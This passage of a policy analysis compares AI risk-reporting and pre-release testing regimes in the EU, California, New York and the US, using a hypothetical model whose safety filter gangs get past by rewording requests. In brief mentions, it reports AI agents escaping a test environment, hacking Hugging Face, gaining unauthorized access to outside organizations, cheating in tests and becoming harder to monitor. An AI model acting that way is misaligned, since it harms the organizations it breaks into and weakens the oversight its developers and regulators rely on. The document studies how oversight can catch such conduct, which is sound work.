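- It compared its existing policies with the four functions and found that they broadly matched.
- It applied some of the 72 subcategories to its company but not to this particular model.
- It applied the relevant subcategories to this model and kept the documents.
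- It did all that and had outside experts check the documents and repeat some of the tests.

Only the last two involve an assessment of the model, and even the last doesn't mean that the risk is low, because the outside experts might confirm both that the developer followed its process correctly and that the model is dangerous. A developer could describe itself as aligned with the framework whether it refused to release Model M or released it under a high risk tolerance. A company that has never used the framework might release a model too weak to harm anyone.

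Model M's developer could write a more informative statement: "We applied 40 subcategories of version 1.0 to this model, and we list the other 32 with our reasons for omitting them. We tolerate $10 million a year of added harm from attacks on hospitals. We estimate $5 million if each gang tries once and $13.6 million if each tries three times, so we are releasing the model only to vetted hospitals." A hospital could then ask how the developer vets its customers and whether a gang could pass the vetting.

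## Written reports to regulators and the public in the EU, California and New York

Model M's developer can turn its finished assessment into three documents. The full confidential report goes to a regulator and contains everything, including the rewordings that got past the filter. The redacted report is the same text with some passages blacked out, so readers can see where something is missing. The public summary is a new, much shorter text, and readers usually cannot tell what the developer left out.

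The EU relies on a full report to the regulator and a public summary. California and New York rely mainly on public documents, which developers may redact, and on short confidential summaries about internal use. In all three places, a developer can release its model without waiting for anyone to approve what it has filed.

### The EU's Model Report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company that offers such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

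The Model Report comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and Article 55 does not mention it. The Code is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet Article 55. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

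The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* web page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to the few signatories with the most advanced models, so most of the 21 will probably never file a Model Report.

#### What the report contains

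| Part | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Model and behavior | How the model works, how the developer trained it and how it differs from earlier ones; its past and expected uses, including in building or overseeing other models; the versions on offer; the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its standing instructions |
| Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail; how the company decided, and whether outsiders influenced the decision |
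| Risk analysis | How staff looked for risks; their assumptions about use; their scenarios and estimates; a comparison of the risk with safeguards on and the risk from the fully elicited model |
| Evaluations | All relevant results, with methods, scoring, elicitation and human baselines; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation; the access and resources that testers had |
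| Safeguards | Each safety measure and its limitations; the kinds of thieves that security should stop, and how it stops them |
| Plans | How the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ |
| Outside reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators; if there were none, a justification |
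| Wider changes | Anything about the model that alters the general risk, such as a new way to improve capabilities or reasoning that people find harder to read |

The reasons for proceeding resemble a safety case. Model M's developer would have to state in writing that its justification no longer holds if gangs make more than 400 attempts a year, and the AI Office could later compare that number with police records.

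The random samples let officials check a developer's description of a test, but five are often too few to reveal occasional misbehavior. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, the chance that five random samples contain no cheating is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a conclusion depends on the model behaving well.

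Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified. They could search through a public call lasting 20 business days, for example. A developer that found nobody must count the missing review as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If evaluators do write a report, the developer includes it in the file only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so it could use its contract with the reviewer to keep a critical review out. The Code partly remedies this by letting evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had.

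#### Deciding what risk is acceptable

The developer defines its own acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, it normally sets tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It then adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that people might get around.

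Signatories promise to proceed only if they find each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If Model M had ten risk scenarios, keeping each one under its own limit would no longer be enough for the model to pass.

A developer under the EU rules could still choose a high risk tolerance, as it could under the NIST framework. But it has to justify that choice in writing to a regulator that can investigate and fine it, whereas NIST does not ask for such a document.

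#### Deadlines, updates and similar models

A developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. It can redact only what national security law requires. Under the Code, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a developer can file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must then send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see its test results.

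The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification, such as a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or evidence that an important test was misleading. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace them within a month. The developer must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval.

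Suppose Model M's developer then builds a smaller, cheaper version. The developer can treat it as a "similarly safe or safer" model if its benchmark scores are at most negligibly higher than Model M's, and the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of nothing else that materially raises the risk. The developer must also know Model M well and still have good reason to consider Model M safe. The smaller version then needs no outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or public summary, but the developer must explain in its Model Report why the version qualifies. If Model M later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another model for the comparison or do the work it skipped.

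If the problem with Model M is a jailbreak that also works on the small version, six months is a long time to wait. The developer should reassess the small version at once, and the general rule on updates seems to require this.

The public gets much less. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories to the Code publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards if published. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code sets no deadline for publishing it.

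#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information.

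The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models have systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and some about copyright.

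The safety questions had become urgent that summer after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). By December 6, officials were assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently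 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. Article 55, however, covers risks that stem from a model's development, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's life starts with its main training run. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the article better, because a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it. But if the courts reject that reading, the AI Office may have little power over a dangerous model until its release.

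### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, protection of unreleased model weights, responses to incidents and risks from internal use. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

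The framework must also describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is an obvious candidate. The clause does not require a developer to adopt any particular standard, but a developer that promises to follow one can break the law by failing to do so. METR's draft is a template for companies that want a single framework for California and the EU, and it marks which rules each passage comes from.

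Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer publishes a transparency report. Every frontier developer, large or small, has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card instead of a separate document.

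"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition here. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft, without meaningful human oversight;
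- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the unredacted information for five years and, where those concerns permit, describe what kind of material it removed and why. The developer decides what to remove, but the state's lawyers may later compare the two versions.

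The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a large developer failing to publish a report, breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

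An early complaint showed that a violation can be hard to establish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. The dispute was therefore about the framework's wording. The group could publicize its complaint but not sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the act.

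### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, who amended it in 2026. The version they first passed would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act omits this ban and closely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and similar requirements for public documents.

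The remaining differences mostly concern supervision. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, whose fees will fund it. The office can write further rules and will publish annual reports. Developers must file a statement with the office identifying their owners.

New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The EU's Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Penalties in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

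The office could matter more than the fines, because a financial regulator is used to reading companies' risk reports and asking for better ones, and officials can change rules faster than legislators can change a statute. Bills in Congress that would override state law could end the arrangement before it has produced much.

| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market; presumed above 10^25 operations | Deploying a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely as in California |
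| Content | Full Model Report, with reasons for proceeding | Framework; transparency report; summaries of risk from internal use | Largely as in California, plus a statement of ownership |
| Recipient | AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Timing | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Transparency report by release; internal summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Largely as in California |
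| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets; public version can omit them | Redactions with reasons; internal summaries exempt from public records requests | Similar redactions |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Reports on internal use

A large developer in California sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes in writing. Nobody can obtain the summaries through a public records request.

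This summary is the only routine report in California that could describe a model before the public has heard of it. But because summaries are three months apart, a developer could start using a model such as Mythos Preview just after one summary and announce it before the next. The EU's Code also leaves this gap open. It requires a developer to describe how it has used the model, including to build and oversee other models, but the developer can wait to send the description until the model goes on sale.

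Maheshwari and colleagues would avoid this delay by timing reports to new internal models rather than to set dates. They designed a single report that would satisfy the rules in the EU, California and New York. It covers the means, motive and opportunity for two kinds of threat: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who abuses the model.

For Model M, the report might say that the model can write working attacks (means), that it sometimes ignores the limits of a test (a possible motive), and that 40 employees can run it without the filter (opportunity). A high rating on one factor alone is not necessarily alarming. For example, if Model M could write attacks but had no network access, it would have little opportunity to use them.

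Maheshwari and colleagues propose limiting most of the reporting to the most capable or riskiest internal model, which keeps the work manageable. They would send the details about insiders mainly to regulators, which is sensible because a public list of which employees can bypass which controls would help a spy decide whom to bribe.

### One finding in each document

Suppose Model M is large enough to fall under the EU, California and New York rules. The developer is releasing it only to vetted hospitals because of a finding that a gang trying three times has a 27% chance of getting past the filter, which raises the added harm to $13.6 million a year.

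| Document | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Full Model Report | The 27% and $13.6 million figures, sample transcripts, the rewordings that worked, and the reasons for restricting release |
| Redacted version of that report | The same page without the rewordings, and a note that publishing them would endanger the public |
| Public summary in the EU | "Persistent users can get past our filter, so only vetted hospitals can use the model." |
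| Transparency report in California or New York | Possibly nothing |
| Summary of internal use | Nothing about gangs, but perhaps the chance that Model M attacks a real network during a test |

The transparency report could omit the finding because attacks on hospitals may not count as a catastrophic risk under the state definition. Each attack costs $50 million, so a single incident would have to hit at least 21 hospitals to exceed the $1 billion threshold, even if all of the cost counted as property damage. The clause on cyberattacks without human oversight would not apply either, because people in the gang would be directing the attack. In the EU, cyberattack is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, and the Code's description of that risk includes making attacks easier for malicious actors.

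A developer may include the finding in its California report anyway, and a careful one would. But the absence of ransomware from a California transparency report isn't evidence that the developer found no danger.

### Arguments over sharing

Noam Kolt and colleagues argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers should report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. If they shared that knowledge, other developers could manage their risks better and lawmakers could write rules aimed at real dangers. Few people dispute the general case for reporting, and most disagreements are about how much to share and with whom.

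#### Trade secrets

A Model Report describes the developer's plans for the next six months and may include new training techniques. Both would be very valuable to a competitor. The usual reply to this concern is that the AI Office doesn't build models and that the AI Act requires its staff to keep such information confidential. This justifies filing the report with the AI Office but not publishing it, which is the EU's approach. But officials change jobs, so the Commission would need strict limits on how soon they can work for a rival developer.

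The case file in an investigation may contain other companies' secrets. Draft EU rules would let a company under investigation see the file only through outside advisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. That would protect the other companies but make it harder for the accused company's own engineers to answer a technical charge.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for omitting conclusions than for omitting methods. For example, Model M's developer can publish how often the filter fails without revealing how it trained the filter.

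#### Dangerous detail

Some passages would directly help criminals, such as the rewordings that defeat Model M's filter or a sample answer from a test on biological weapons. Redaction deals with most of these. But a developer could also redact an embarrassing result on the pretext that it would help criminals, and California's requirement to describe each redaction helps only if somebody checks. An independent reviewer could read the full text and state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage.

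#### Leaks

Redaction does not protect the regulator's own copy, which is unredacted. If every leading developer sends its full report to the same office, a spy could steal them all in one break-in. The Code lets the AI Office specify a secure channel, and California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need it. A regulator could also read the most dangerous pages on the developer's premises without keeping copies. Officials would then be slower to consult those pages in an emergency, so this method is better suited to a toxin recipe than to a description of how to shut down a model.

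Confidential filing also protects the public less if developers get used to it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a corporate blog post that OpenAI's agent had hacked Hugging Face. The regulator therefore received a public document before any confidential one.

#### Less candid writing

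Staff who expect a regulator or a hospital's lawyers to read their reports may stop writing admissions such as "we don't know whether this filter works." Lawyers may also remove such admissions before filing. This objection seems the hardest to answer, because nobody can see what staff were afraid to write.

The Code reduces the temptation in a few ways. Developers must list the limitations of their safeguards and the conditions under which their justification would fail, so a report with no doubts in it is incomplete. Random samples show what the model did, however cautiously staff describe it. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It would also help if regulators treated an honestly reported weakness more leniently than a concealed one, because other companies will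 stop admitting serious doubts if the first to do so gets the largest fine.

Developers probably write more candidly when a report is confidential, which is a reason to keep the full report separate from the public summary. The drawback is that the summary may sound more confident than the full report. Regulators who have both should compare them, and a developer should have to correct a summary that omits the main doubt in its full report.

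#### Regulators' capacity

Reports are of little use unless people with the right skills read them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, according to the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk.

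If 15 companies each filed two reports a year, the AI Office would receive 30. A staff of 36 could read that many carefully, but checking them would be much harder, because officials would have to repeat tests, interview employees and examine computing records. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

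The expertise of California's Office of Emergency Services is in disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and it receives only summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from internal use, so an official there could hardly tell a sound assessment from a poor one. New York's fees should make it easier for the state to hire specialists, if it can compete with AI companies on pay.

Filing is useful even when regulators can check only some of what they receive, because a dated report commits the developer to a position that investigators can return to after an incident. The chance of a check can also keep developers honest, much as tax authorities audit a small share of returns and the chance of an audit keeps many other filers honest. Limited capacity is a reason to hire people and to choose carefully what to check. The AI Office could read every developer's reasons for proceeding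 and then verify the claim that matters most to each decision. For Model M, that would be the claim about how often a persistent gang gets past the filter.

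## Government access to models before release

A regulator who reads Model M's report sees only the tests its developer chose to run. With access to the model, government staff can choose the tasks, write the prompts, read the logs and judge for themselves what the model can do. They might repeat the developer's trial or test something the developer never considered, such as an attack on a military hospital.

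Government testers may also know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may have watched criminal gangs at work or know of unpublished software flaws, so it can set tasks closer to real attacks. But testing a model reveals little about the company that built it. Officials still need the developer's written assessment because they can't learn by testing Model M how many employees can run it without the filter, what went wrong in training or why executives think the remaining risk is acceptable.

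US policy has moved from requiring reports on models toward seeking access to them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the government their red-team test results, along with information about training and the security of the weights. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. His Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, imposes no such requirement but invites developers to provide access to unreleased models, which is more revealing than a report.

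### The testing agreements

The US government was already testing some unreleased models by agreement. NIST's testing center signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum with each company that allows the institute to access that company's major new models. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

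The agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' cooperation. In 2024 it and the American institute tested OpenAI's o1 on hacking, biology and software development before the model's release. The model solved 45% of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity tasks, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%, a difference of only four tasks. The two institutes cautioned that their testing time was limited.

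The developer usually gets detailed findings privately. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards. Such findings can make a model safer even if officials have no power to stop its release.

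The public sees much less. The two institutes published their report on o1, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, that in June 2026 officials directed the American center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new order. During such a pause, a developer can truthfully say that the government tested its model, but customers have no way to find out whether the results were good.

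| | US testing center | UK AI Security Institute | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials test | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment | Cyber capabilities, on a classified benchmark |
| When | Before and after release | Before and after release | For up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the developer gets | Private findings, including flaws to fix | Private findings, including flaws to fix | Assessments "as appropriate" |
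| What the public gets | Some reports, until the pause of June 2026 | Some reports | No required publication |

Companies can also stop giving voluntary access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The break was short, at least for Anthropic, since AISI was among the outside testers of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

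Government tests carry risks of their own, as AISI's incident with Claude Mythos 5 showed. A government that asks for unreleased models therefore needs containment as good as the developer's.

### What the 2026 order provides

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. An earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump called off a planned signing in May because he worried about slowing American companies in their race with China, and the final order cut the review period to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

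Section 3 covers unreleased models. In the text published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead work on a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult NIST, among others.
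2. **Designation.** A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. **Access.** Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply.
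4. **Early users.** The government and the developer together select the trusted partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order also rules out using Section 3 to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

The order places the 30-day review before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If Model M's developer planned to give the model to selected hospitals on June 1 and to everyone on July 1, officials could have access from May 2, two months before the public. Thirty days is enough for benchmarks and red-teaming, but not for anything like the laboratory trial with novices, in which the sessions alone took eight weeks.

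Under Biden's order, a developer could determine whether its model was covered by counting the computing operations used to train it, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model meets a classified threshold.

Section 3 does not specify what happens after the tests. It sets no level of risk at which a developer should delay release, and no procedure for a developer that disagrees with the officials. It also does not call for the developer's own risk assessment, so officials could learn that Model M is excellent at writing attacks without seeing the evidence about its filter. Designating a model as covered brings it into the process but is not a finding that it is too dangerous to release.

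### The unpublished framework

The order left most practical details to a voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through the framework with invited companies.

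Public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that limits employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials, rather than a single office, take part in the review.

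Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release. This avoids testing a version that later changes, but it leaves little time to fix serious problems. It also means the company's staff may have used the model for months before officials see it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies still didn't know exactly how to start the process or who would review their models. They had been unable to photograph the final text and were partly relying on memory. The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before release, although an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face that summer. That incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a review just before release would not have prevented it.

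The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, six companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, a public set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

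The force's first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any such behavior (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that warns the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This system could fill part of the gap in the August framework, but it won't necessarily inform the public.

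On October 15 the force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself on safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

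In December the six signers accepted dates for their commitments. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December 31 commitment on auditing by hiring an auditor, without completing an audit.

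These steps deal with incidents and companies' internal controls. They do not settle whether a developer is free to refuse the 30-day review.

### How voluntary is the review?

Two events in the weeks after the order made companies doubt that they could refuse.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Export controls restrict what a company can provide to foreigners. A company that sells a model online can't easily tell which users are foreign, so the controls can force it to cut off everyone. Fable was available again by July 17, when the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, analyzed its restriction and return.

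On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to the public as planned. It said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, goes further and describes the partners as vetted by the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

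The administration says publicly that the process is voluntary. The order describes advanced AI as a source of new national security concerns and promises to work closely with industry. Both events can be read as consistent with a voluntary process. Export controls rest on separate legal powers, so using them on Anthropic did not formally make the review compulsory. OpenAI complied with a request without being ordered to.

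OpenAI presented its decision as the best way to work with the administration toward wider access, but said that such government access should not become "the long-term default". This statement shows that OpenAI cooperated reluctantly, but not what it thought would happen if it refused.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner also argues that every developer faces an implicit threat after what happened to Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute also called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise".

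Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February over whether the department could label it a supply chain risk. If that dispute contributed to the export controls, they are weaker evidence of an implicit threat to developers that had no dispute with the government. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But OpenAI had to decide two weeks later without knowing the government's motives, and it could reasonably have feared similar treatment.

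"Voluntary" therefore describes the order accurately, but it describes OpenAI's choice in June poorly. "De facto licensing" fits the GPT-5.6 launch better, since the company waited for clearance before releasing the model widely. Two cases in one summer don't prove that every later model needs clearance. The best evidence against the charge of de facto licensing would be a developer that declined the review, launched on schedule and suffered no consequences.

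Cato adds that an informal system can be worse than a formal one because companies have almost no way to challenge it. This seems true of the request to OpenAI, since a company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal, whereas an applicant who is refused a license can usually demand reasons and go to court. Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a law that includes such protections.

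### Cyber risk and secret criteria

People who accept government testing can still object to the scope of this review. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could replace a rare expert in biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The administration had practical reasons to begin with cyberattacks. Mythos had just made the danger urgent, and testers can check whether an attack works far more safely than they can check instructions for making a virus. NIST's center can test for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, and the framework's reported definition refers to national security risks in general. These points address much of the criticism in practice. But if coverage depends only on the order's benchmark, the order gives the developer of a dangerous biology model no reason to offer it for review.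 An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes the broader complaint that the framework seems to leave out many core safety concerns.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because if the NSA published its tasks, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and foreign spies could learn which weaknesses worry the agency most. This reasoning does not apply to the procedure, such as who reviews a model, how long each step takes and how a company can object. The order did not classify the framework. When asked why it was staying private, an official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

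That refusal does not explain the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). Secrecy also works against the government's aim, because companies that officials did not brief may stay out of a process they know too little about, as Semafor reports. One source told Axios that the government was, in effect, telling companies that they know what "covered model" means. A large company in regular contact with the White House can manage without a clearer definition, but the small developer of a model like M might not learn that officials considered it covered until they objected to its launch.

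### One agency, two roles

The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as covered. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director also decides which models meet that standard, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. If the benchmark contained a faulty task that no model could solve, like the one AISI once misconfigured, the NSA might underrate every model it tested.

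Liu proposes letting federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and resources but considers it manageable because the centers already work under defense contracts.

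The order's wording is less clear than Liu suggests. The sentence about the NSA's director follows a phrase about setting the threshold, while the clause on individual models refers only to the "Federal Government". According to Axios, several officials also take part in reviews. But other agencies can hardly act as a check if they all rely on the same classified scores. The proposal's weaker point is that the assessors would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which funds them and includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors but would be less likely to object if the department wanted a particular result.

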